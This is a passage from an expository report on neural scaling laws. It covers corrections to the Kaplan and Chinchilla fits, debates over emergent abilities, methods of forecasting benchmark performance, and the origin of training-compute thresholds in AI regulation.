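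A model with a million parameters outside the embedding table has about 4.7 million in the table. For a model with a billion parameters outside the table, the table adds less than 5%. Going from the smaller model to the larger one therefore multiplies Kaplan's count, which excludes the table, by 1,000 but the full count by only about 180. If the best model size is a smooth function of compute under the full count, it appears to grow faster under Kaplan's count, and this distortion is greatest among small models.

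To measure the effect, Pearce and Song rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of the parameter count without embeddings and generated artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range. Fitting a power law to the best of these gave an exponent of 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with a later refit. Kaplan's team had reported 0.73. Pearce and Song then trained five real models with fewer than 5 million parameters. From these runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. The exponent stayed between 0.46 and 0.49 when they changed the learning-rate schedule, as long as they chose a good learning rate for each model.

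The same approach largely explains why the two studies reported different exponents for loss against compute. Kaplan's raw fit had an exponent of 0.057 and no floor. The Chinchilla formula gives 0.155 or 0.178, depending on the constants, for the part of the loss above the floor. When Pearce and Song fitted a power law without a floor to their artificial small-scale curves, they got about 0.07.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, studied the question experimentally, with over 900 training runs on two collections of web text. They first reproduced the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan found before correcting for batch size, and then changed the method step by step.

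| Set-up | Parameter exponent, OpenWebText2 | Parameter exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Output layer included in the compute count | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup as well | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Batch size and optimiser tuned, constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The output layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's models also used the embedding table for this step, which may be why the team left the step's arithmetic out of the compute count along with the table's parameters. In Porian and colleagues' study, the omission understated compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

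During warmup, the opening phase of training, the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Kaplan's team used 3,000 updates of warmup for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. This could be longer than the best run length for a small model, so small models needed extra tokens to get past the warmup. The extra tokens raised the best number of tokens at small budgets, which made that number seem to grow slowly as budgets increased. Porian and colleagues fixed the problem by setting the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters. The batch size of 524,288 tokens caused a similar problem, because a small model used up its budget after only a few hundred updates.

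Neither study supports Hoffmann's explanation. Porian and colleagues recovered an exponent of about 0.5 with a learning rate that stayed constant after warmup, and their predicted model size for Chinchilla's budget was within 15% of the actual size. Decaying the learning rate lowered the loss, more so at larger scale, but had little effect on the best split between model size and data. They tuned their settings on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured the answer they found, but they considered this unlikely after checking how much further tuning might have helped at other ratios.

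The two accounts mostly agree, and counting is the largest factor in both. Porian and colleagues also identified warmup and tuning, which matter for reproducing the raw exponent of 0.88. All these problems are worst in small models. Kaplan's team measured a real pattern in their small runs, but their method partly produced it, and extending it to models a hundred times larger led to poor recommendations.

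### Refitting the Chinchilla formula

Chinchilla's results were partly inconsistent. The team trained the model at 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the training-curve and fixed-budget methods, but the formula implied a much smaller model trained on far more text. The team also reported an implausibly narrow range for the formula's exponent, 0.454 to 0.455.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data on 245 training runs from a published chart. The chart file stored each run as a coloured dot, so they could calculate model size and compute from the dot's position, and loss to within about 0.01 nats from its colour. They excluded five runs with unusually high losses, in which the models had seen less than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

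Their constants differed from the published ones for two reasons. First, the paper printed β as 0.28, although a comment in its source file gave 0.2849. For a dataset of 10^11 tokens, this rounding inflates the data term by about 13%. Second, Hoffmann's team averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the search program stopped before reaching the best fit. Borgeaud, one of the lead authors, confirmed this after Besiroglu and colleagues published their first version.

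| | As printed | Before rounding | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best model size for Chinchilla's compute | 32 billion | 41 billion | 73 billion |
| Tokens per parameter at that size | 93 | 59 | 18 |
| Predicted loss, Gopher | 1.99 | 1.97 | 2.00 |
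| Predicted loss, Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The last four rows come from putting each set of constants into the formula and the solution for the optimum. With the refit, all three of Hoffmann's methods give an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, and Chinchilla is close to the ideal size for its compute budget. Its predicted advantage over Gopher falls by about half, to 0.03 nats.

The early stop also explains the narrow range. To estimate uncertainty, Hoffmann's team repeatedly refitted the formula to random samples of their runs. Each search stopped early, so the constants hardly moved from their starting values. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would need about 600,000 training runs. Their own 80% range for the exponent is about 0.05 wide, and at 10^26 FLOP their fit is consistent with anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

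A second reconstruction supports them. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 points from a Chinchilla chart and found an exponent of about 0.50, with a range about 0.045 wide. It also reproduced the very narrow published range by starting each refit from the solution for the full data instead of running a new search each time.

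The individual constants are much less certain than the split between model size and data that they imply. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five excluded runs back, β rose from 0.37 to 0.45 and B from about 2,100 to 12,500, with a standard error of over 60,000. The loss floor rose from 1.82 to 1.89, but the exponent for the best model size stayed at 0.51. The formula is therefore more reliable for deciding how large a model to build than for estimating how far language models are from perfect prediction.

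The floor on the loss has a large effect on predictions near the legal thresholds. For a model with the best split between size and data, the refitted formula gives a loss of 1.96 nats at 10^24 FLOP, 1.91 at 10^25 and 1.88 at 10^26. A tenfold increase in compute to the European threshold of 10^25 lowers the predicted loss by about 2.4%, whereas Kaplan's law predicts an 11% fall for every tenfold increase. The curve is smooth, with no natural boundary at 10^25 or 10^26.

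A model's loss also depends on how its training compute is divided between parameters and data. Under the refitted formula, a model with 47 billion parameters and about 890 billion training tokens would match Gopher's loss with roughly half of Gopher's compute. Two models on opposite sides of a compute threshold can therefore have the same loss because one developer chose a better split.

The fixed-budget method also has problems. At a fixed budget, the size term falls as the model grows while the data term rises, generally at a different rate. This makes the loss curve lopsided, so a parabola fits it well only near the minimum. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) found systematic errors even when it tested the method on simulated data without noise. It traced errors in extrapolation to the choice of model sizes and budgets, and found signs of the same design problems in prominent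 published studies, although their effect there is hard to quantify.

Results also vary between datasets. According to Porian and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek found a parameter exponent near 0.5 on its main dataset but 0.578 on OpenWebText2, and attributed the difference to OpenWebText2's higher quality. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on OpenWebText2 and suspected that DeepSeek's runs had repeated some of the data. The difference between 0.52 and 0.578 is small compared with the gap between 0.50 and 0.73, but over a thousandfold increase in compute it leads to model sizes that differ by about 50%.

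### Why loss follows a power law

The Chinchilla formula is partly motivated by theory. Hoffmann and colleagues divided the loss into the unpredictability of text, the error of the best possible model of a given size N, and the error left by training on a limited amount of text D. Results for simpler systems suggested that these two errors should shrink roughly as 1/√N and, at best, 1/√D. The fitted exponents were well below 0.5, so the theory suggested the equation's form but did not predict its fitted values.

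Many explanations of scaling laws start from power laws in language itself. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common. However much text a model has seen, there are always rarer words and patterns left to learn. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) deduces scaling laws from Zipf's law in steps. Zipf's law leads to a power law for how vocabulary grows with the length of a text (Heaps' law), which leads to another for how the total unpredictability of a passage grows with its length (Hilberg's hypothesis). Limits on data, parameters and compute then produce a scaling law for loss. Each step needs further assumptions, and the paper leaves open why the unpredictability of language should follow a power law.

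Another theory treats prediction as a collection of separate skills. Suppose the k-th most useful skill reduces the loss in proportion to 1/k^1.5, and larger models learn more skills, starting with the most useful. After a model has learned n skills, the skills it still lacks would reduce the loss by a total roughly proportional to 1/√n. Learning four times as many skills therefore halves this remaining loss. The total falls smoothly even if a model acquires each skill all at once. The power law in this theory comes from an assumption about how useful the skills are.

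In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted scaling-law exponents for cases where the amount of data limits performance. They measured how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much the next token's unpredictability falls as the preceding context gets longer. A formula based on these measurements, with no adjustable constants, closely matched the exponents of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models trained on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. They describe their theory as the first to predict these exponents for modern language models, but it does not cover the effect of model size.

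A January 2026 result complicates explanations of scaling laws based on the structure of language. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small Transformers to predict the next step of random walks on a network of about 8,000 points, joined at random by some 50,000 links. At each point, the walk follows one of the available links, chosen with equal probability. Every point has a similar number of links, so the walks contain nothing like Zipf's law. The loss still followed power laws in both model size and data, with average exponents of about 1.0 and 0.75. An exponential curve fitted worse, with an error seven times larger for model size and 24 times larger for data.

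One reason may be that learning such a network amounts to estimating a table of probabilities. Even a simple program that counts how often each move occurs gets closer to the true probabilities as it sees more moves, with its extra loss falling in proportion to 1/D. Power laws can therefore come from the statistics of learning from a limited sample as well as from the structure of the data.

The structure of the data still affects the exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained models on artificial text that became steadily more like real language. The exponent for model size fell from 0.98, for text in which each token depends only on the one before, to about 0.5 for text generated by a two-layer Transformer. The exponent for data stayed near 0.5 throughout. These experiments show that a scaling law doesn't require a power law in the data. But they were small and used shallow models,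 so they don't show that scaling laws in large language models arise in the same way. The result is compatible with the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, which uses the statistics of language to explain particular exponents.

### Criticism of the standard formula

Barkeshli and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using the Chinchilla formula to find the best balance of model size and data, because it has little theoretical support and conflicts with results from some simple models. They also object that it fits poorly. The formula assumes that data reduces the loss at the same rate for every model size. When they fitted a separate curve for each size in the recovered Chinchilla data, the data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, and the mean squared error was about a sixth of the formula's. Part of that improvement is expected, because separate curves have many more adjustable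 constants.

A better test is to predict runs left out of the fit. Barkeshli and colleagues repeatedly fitted 80% of the data and predicted the other 20%. A small neural network, trained to predict loss from model size and amount of data, had little more than half the formula's error. But its estimate of the best way to split compute between parameters and tokens was almost the same as the formula's, with exponents of 0.48 for parameters and 0.50 for tokens.

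The held-out runs came from the same range of sizes as the fitted runs, so this test is weak evidence about larger models. Flexible methods such as neural networks are often unreliable outside the range of their data, while a fixed formula at least gives a definite prediction there. Extrapolation matters for compute thresholds because the European threshold is more than 3,000 times the largest of Hoffmann's nine fixed budgets.

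The balance may also depend on how developers set up training. Barkeshli and colleagues tried a different way of setting the initial parameters and learning rates as models get wider, and found exponents of about 0.42 for parameters and 0.58 for tokens. They have not tested this in larger models. If it holds there, the best number of tokens per parameter would rise with compute instead of staying near 20.

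## 2022 to 2026: what lower loss says about capability

A developer can use a scaling law to forecast how well its next model will predict text. Forecasting what the model will be able to do is harder, and researchers have argued since 2022 about how much harder. The dispute began over abilities that small models lacked and larger ones seemed to gain suddenly.

### Sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart of scores against training compute, the line for such an ability stays flat at the level of guessing and then rises steeply, so extending the flat part would predict no progress.

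One example from Wei and colleagues is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute. Scores rose only with the 13-billion-parameter version, which took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP before their scores rose on the same test. Wei and colleagues therefore didn't treat the compute an ability requires as fixed, and they expected that better training data could lower it.

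Another example is Word in Context, the test of word meanings on which GPT-3 had done little better than chance. Chinchilla, given one example, did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers thought the architecture might be the cause and suggested training a similarly large model that processes text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the one-directional design, but its scores still jumped between a version trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and the full model at 2.5 × 10^24. One large model's failure on a task was therefore poor evidence that the next would fail. Wei and colleagues counted dozens of other tasks on which the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance, and considered these prime candidates for future emergence.

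### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model's loss on the tokens of an answer is L, its chance of getting one token right is p = e^(−L). Many tests give credit only if every token is right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of getting k tokens right is:

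p^k = e^(−kL)

The table shows an invented case in which answers are ten tokens long, and the loss starts at 1 nat and halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute | Loss per token (nats) | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 1.000 | 37% | 0.005% | 6.3 |
| × 10 | 0.500 | 61% | 0.7% | 3.9 |
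| × 100 | 0.250 | 78% | 8% | 2.2 |
| × 1,000 | 0.125 | 88% | 29% | 1.2 |
| × 10,000 | 0.063 | 94% | 54% | 0.6 |
| × 100,000 | 0.031 | 97% | 73% | 0.3 |

The loss follows an ordinary power law, and the chance of getting a single token right rises by less from each model to the next. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the start, but the chance of a fully correct answer stays near zero for the first two models and then climbs quickly. A small test makes this climb look even more sudden. With 100 questions, the second model has about an even chance of getting none right, so it could look as incapable as the first.

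Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. The usual score gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option, and none otherwise. The probability of the correct option can therefore keep rising without earning credit until it exceeds that of the wrong option the model rates most likely.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The share of fully correct four- and five-digit answers jumped with model size, but performance improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens. After generating more test problems, they also found that even the smallest models were right more often than chance.

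Other evidence came from BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tests. If emergence were a property of the tasks, it should appear under any reasonable metric. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two of the collection's 39 preferred metrics, multiple-choice grading and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases. When they replaced multiple-choice grading with the Brier score for LaMDA, the sudden jumps in performance disappeared. The Brier score measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer. They also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported it, by scoring them with a pass mark.

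The formula p^k is a simplification, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged, because mistakes are not independent. If a model's mistakes are concentrated in a few answers, more of its answers are fully correct than the formula predicts.

### When only complete success counts

The metric explanation accounts for how a score can jump while the loss falls smoothly. Wei and colleagues had already seen this pattern on six BIG-bench tasks, where the loss improved among small models whose scores had not moved. They considered the explanation incomplete, partly because emergence also appeared in classification tasks, where the model chooses among set answers. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice grading is also all-or-nothing. Wei and colleagues also pointed out that strict scoring of final answers doesn't explain why the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning should suddenly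 improve.

The all-or-nothing score is also right for some purposes. A program with one wrong token may not run, and an account number with one wrong digit does not identify the right account. A regulator worried about working attack code would care about the column for ten correct tokens, where the ability does appear quickly. The smooth measure is still useful because it can show progress before the first complete success.

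In principle, a smooth trend in p makes the jump predictable, but the effect of a small forecasting error grows with the length of the task. Suppose a model will have a loss of 0.01 nats per token on a 100-token answer, and a forecaster predicts 0.06. The model will succeed 37% of the time, but the forecast implies a success rate of 0.25%. An error of 0.05 nats would be respectable for a prediction of average loss, but here it would cause the forecaster to miss a useful ability.

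Later research has narrowed the claim that emergence is an artefact of measurement. According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists did not think the Stanford work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews how well results from small models carry over to large ones, concludes that carefully chosen metrics remove some but not all of the irregularity in task scores.

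### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI tested predictions of both loss and task scores on GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. The team fitted a power law with a floor to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run started, without using any of its partial results, and the forecast was highly accurate.

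The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of programming problems that a model solves by writing short Python functions. The score is the pass rate, the share of attempts that work. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, OpenAI fitted this relationship, where α and k are positive constants:

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The left-hand side behaves like a loss. It is zero if every attempt succeeds, 0.69 if half succeed on every problem, and 2.3 if a tenth do. By forecasting this quantity, OpenAI avoided the sharp bend that an ordinary score can have.

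The team set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report's chart covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were nearly as accurate, except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

This is good evidence that a developer can forecast improvement on tasks its small models can already do occasionally. OpenAI fitted the curve only to problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in many attempts, because it could not estimate very low pass rates. The forecast therefore gives no information about problems the small models could not solve, which are the ones where an ability might emerge. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

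OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remain hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### From loss to task scores

Most later forecasts divide the problem into two steps. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a version based on a "ladder" of small models that together use about 1% of the target model's compute. The first step predicts the loss on a task's correct answers from the number of parameters and training tokens. The second converts that loss into accuracy.

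For the second step, researchers often use an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. An error in the predicted loss barely changes the predicted accuracy on the flat parts but can change it considerably on the steep part. If all the small models are on the lower flat part, their scores also reveal little about where accuracy will start to rise.

Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict for another reason, which Schaeffer and other colleagues examined in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A model's loss on the correct option doesn't reflect how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 10% and one wrong option 12%, while a larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The larger model's loss on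 the correct option is 0.69 nats lower, but it still answers wrongly. Predicting accuracy therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options as well.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often task scores follow a simple trend. They reanalysed 46 tasks from a 2024 study in which Gadre and colleagues trained models on several collections of text. On 18 of the tasks, or 39%, scores improved smoothly enough to fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, varied too erratically to fit, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden rise.

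The text used to measure loss also affected the results. The team used a test of answering questions in conversation to compare models trained on two web-text collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, the models trained on RedPajama reached good scores sooner. When they measured it on computer code, the ranking reversed. Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and showed three whose trends differed from one study to the other. Scores on a common-sense test, for example, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean scaling law in the other, perhaps because of details such as the number of answer choices.

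The 61% figure comes from 46 tasks in a single study, so it does not tell us what share of all abilities is unpredictable. Some apparent failures also reflect a narrow range of models. One reading test seemed to have no trend in one of the two studies, but a trend emerged in the other, whose models covered a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues also left open the possibility that better methods will overcome the problems. Their results show that a forecaster has to establish a trend for each task and set-up before relying on it.

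Other researchers have found much more regularity. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that a simple law predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training compute, without first predicting loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network that takes a model's past scores and its losses on individual tokens as input. Across 66 tasks, its predictions of accuracy were off by an average of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic scaling laws. Because it needs these earlier results, this method can predict the rest of a training run but cannot forecast a run from its compute budget alone.

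Differences in method explain much of the disagreement. Direct laws of this kind work for models built to a single recipe, and for tasks on which the models already do better than chance. *Small-Scale Experiments* identifies training data as another important condition, citing a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. In that study, models with the same loss had similar abilities if they had trained on the same data, even when they differed in size, architecture or tokenizer. A developer can meet this condition within its own series of models, but a regulator usually can't when comparing several developers that each use a different data mix.

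### Predicting one ability from others

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected test scores from 77 publicly available models instead of training their own. The tests covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. The models came from 21 families, which are sets of models built in much the same way at different sizes, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

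They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first combination, close to an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. A second, weighted towards mathematics and code, and a third, mostly programming, brought the total to about 97%. A model that does well on one standard test therefore usually does well on the others.

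Written for a single measure of capability, S, their theory has two equations:

S = θ × log C + ν

log-odds of success on a task = β × S + α

The constants θ and ν describe how efficiently a family turns compute into capability. They differ between families, so the same amount of compute can produce different values of S. The constants β and α describe the task and are the same for every family. Within a family, the first equation fit well, and compute accounted for over 90% of the variation in the main capability measure.

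Ruan and colleagues applied the method to four tasks from the list of emergent abilities, including two-digit multiplication and unscrambling words. They fitted the curves to models trained with no more than 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or a quarter of that for arithmetic, and predicted the scores of larger models. Because they examined nearly a hundred models instead of the usual handful, the apparent jumps showed up as steep but smooth curves. They could often forecast where the rise would come using only models that did slightly better than chance. Predictions from training compute alone had much larger errors.

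The method also used weaker models' results to predict how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 would act as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. Programming scores were especially informative. This was a small test because there were so few strong models to predict. The team ran a firmer test on other tasks, publishing its prediction curves in May 2024, before some of the models used in the test existed. That September, it checked the curves against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1, and found the predictions accurate.

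These forecasts require a model's scores on standard tests, which are available only once the model exists. They can help an evaluator decide which difficult abilities to investigate in a finished model. Before training, only a developer that knows the constants for its own model family can use the first equation to make a forecast from a compute budget.

### Average capability across many models

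The correlation between tests suggests that a single number can summarise general capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, nearly 40 at launch, into one scale. A single test stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, but the index can track progress across easier and harder tests. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that converts an index value into an expected score. In November 2026 it moved the index to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to its *Our latest work*.

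Epoch AI also measured how similarly 15 benchmarks rank models, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The index's median correlation with the individual benchmarks was higher, at 0.90 (ranging from 0.46 to 0.96), partly because the index is calculated from those benchmarks.

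Epoch AI says that general capability is strongly correlated with both training compute and release date. The effects of the two are hard to separate because newer models tend to use both more compute and better methods. The correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. Almost any test will rank Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, above GPT-2 XL, from 2019, but the order of models released within a few months of each other may vary from test to test.

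Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a single benchmark of hard multiple-choice science questions, shows the same general rise. Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP struggled to do better than guessing. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, notes that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 did better than older ones trained with the same compute, and warns that the trend leaves out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no estimates of their compute.

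Comparing models within a family removes some of these complications. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses the statistical approach behind the Epoch index, estimates how much capability rises with the logarithm of compute. On its scale, the slope was 0.18 for the first LLaMA family and 0.20 for Llama 2. The study excludes distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of other models, because the compute of their final training run understates the total used to produce them. It also cautions that better methods could change the slope, so the gain from extra compute could differ between generations of models.

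*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examined a measure closer to practical work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and the fit was reasonably accurate over about four orders of magnitude. The smaller Llama models had trained on the same text as the largest, which was more than the compute-optimal amount for their size, so the study also used the Chinchilla formula to adjust for the imbalance.

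Average capability is therefore the easiest of these quantities to predict. Models trained with more compute have generally performed better across compute ranges of a thousandfold or more, especially within a model family.

### The score of one model

Predicting a particular model's score from its compute is less reliable. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They divided the variation in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, among three factors: training compute, release period and developer.

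Compute accounted for 32% of the variation among all 809 models, and 45% among 122 models from ten major developers. Depending on the sample, compute, developer and date together left between 32% and 47% of the variation unexplained. The team suggests that specialisation, fine-tuning and experimentation are likely causes of these remaining differences between individual models.

Mertens and colleagues also report a higher figure, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They calculated that compute contributed 77% of the fitted performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model at the start of their data, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best at the end. Training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between the two, enough to outweigh most other differences. The calculation explains why the leading models scored so high, but it is of little use for judging how accurately one could have predicted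 an unfamiliar model's score.

The regression also shows how large the errors can be. A tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would take a model from 50% to about 69%. Yet even after adjusting for developer and release period, the team found that a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency performed as if it had 41 times as much compute as one at the 10th percentile.

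That 41-fold gap equals about 1.27 in log-odds. If the spread is symmetrical, models with a predicted score of 50% would actually score from about 35% at the 10th percentile to 65% at the 90th. The gap is larger than the effect of a tenfold increase in compute, so a model can outscore another from the same developer and period that used ten times as much compute.

A developer forecasting its own next model can do much better, as OpenAI did, because it knows how the model will be built and trained and can measure smaller versions. However, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training to follow instructions or match human preferences can substantially shift a model's scores without any change in pretraining compute.

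### A specific hazardous skill

The studies above measured general knowledge, mathematics, programming and ordinary agent tasks. Applying their results to skills such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping to make a biological weapon requires inference, and there are several reasons to expect compute to predict such skills less well than it predicts general scores.

Narrower abilities vary more between models. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers may have deliberately trained for mathematics. A developer could also concentrate on code or biology, or leave certain material out of the training data, and the model's total compute would then poorly predict its skill in that area.

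Many hazardous tasks also require every step in a chain to succeed. If an attack has 20 independent steps and the model cannot recover from a mistake, a 90% success rate at each step gives a 12% chance of completing the attack. At 95% the chance is 36%, and at 98% it is 67%. A small gain in reliability, well within the error of most forecasts, could therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. A model that can detect and retry failed steps would usually succeed at a lower per-step rate, which makes it even harder to calculate when that change will happen.

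Forecasting also works best once smaller models have begun to succeed. OpenAI needed at least occasional successes on each programming problem, and Ruan and colleagues used models that performed slightly better than chance. If no model has ever completed a dangerous task, neither method has a direct trend to extend. Evaluators can instead measure the task's separate steps or give partial credit, as Schaeffer's work suggests, but they must know in advance which steps matter.

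A high general score also does not establish that a model can complete a particular job, harmless or harmful, so evaluators still have to test it on that job. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a test of six models on real tasks from its own work. Two of them, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest values on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but none of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

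## 2023 and 2024: how compute thresholds entered law

An evaluator can test a model for dangerous skills only once the model exists. In 2023, several researchers who wanted regulation to begin earlier, while a company was still planning or training a model, proposed basing it on training compute, which can be measured in advance. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, lists supporters of the idea among both academics and AI companies. In May 2023, OpenAI suggested a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute, and Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today" for deciding which models to regulate. By the end of October, a US executive order included a compute threshold.

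### The proposal

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) worked out the argument in detail in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers. They used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable general-purpose models that could endanger public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Because such abilities can appear without warning, safeguards on a released model can fail, and models can spread through publication or theft, they concluded that rules should cover development as well as use. A company would have to know before training whether the rules applied to its next model, so the legal definition could not depend on tests of the finished model.

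One option the team gave was to cover any general-purpose model trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP. Such a rule is simple and objective, and a company can apply it to its own plans. It also spares developers who could not afford to comply, because 10^26 FLOP would cost around $100 million or more in computing alone. The team suggested the same figure as the ceiling for a blanket exemption, so that universities and small companies could be certain the rules did not apply to them.

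Another option was to regulate every model that seemed likely to outperform the best one already shown to be safe. This rule would adjust as evidence came in, but a regulator would need a company's confidential information to judge which changes in data or design might make a new model more dangerous.

Anderljung and colleagues made no firm recommendation and found none of the options fully satisfying. They expected better methods to produce more capability from the same compute, so a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models. One remedy was a threshold that falls by a formula as new models do better on standard tests. They also saw that someone could take a published model from just below the threshold and train it further, so they suggested light duties for developers who publish models within a factor of 10 or 100 of the threshold.

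### What the proposal took from scaling research

Anderljung and colleagues cited Kaplan, Henighan, Hoffmann and Hestness for the claim that overall performance improves smoothly with compute, parameters and data. They explained that performance here meant loss, and that loss was an unreliable guide to performance on individual tasks. They relied on a literature review by Pablo Villalobos for the claim that compute also improves performance on many practical tasks.

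"Frontier AI Regulation" cites Wei's work on emergent abilities to argue that a regulator can't assume a new model is safe because the previous one was, since a particular ability can appear suddenly. It responds to Schaeffer's argument that the apparent jumps come from how the abilities are scored by saying that often only complete success matters, and that nobody knows in advance which smoother measure will predict that success.

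The proposal therefore depended on scaling being regular on average but irregular in detail. Compute was a reasonable sign of where new abilities might appear, but testing was needed because scaling was irregular. This supports using a threshold to decide which models to examine more than it supports judging every model above the threshold dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues thought that no general-purpose model had yet reached the level of danger they had in mind.

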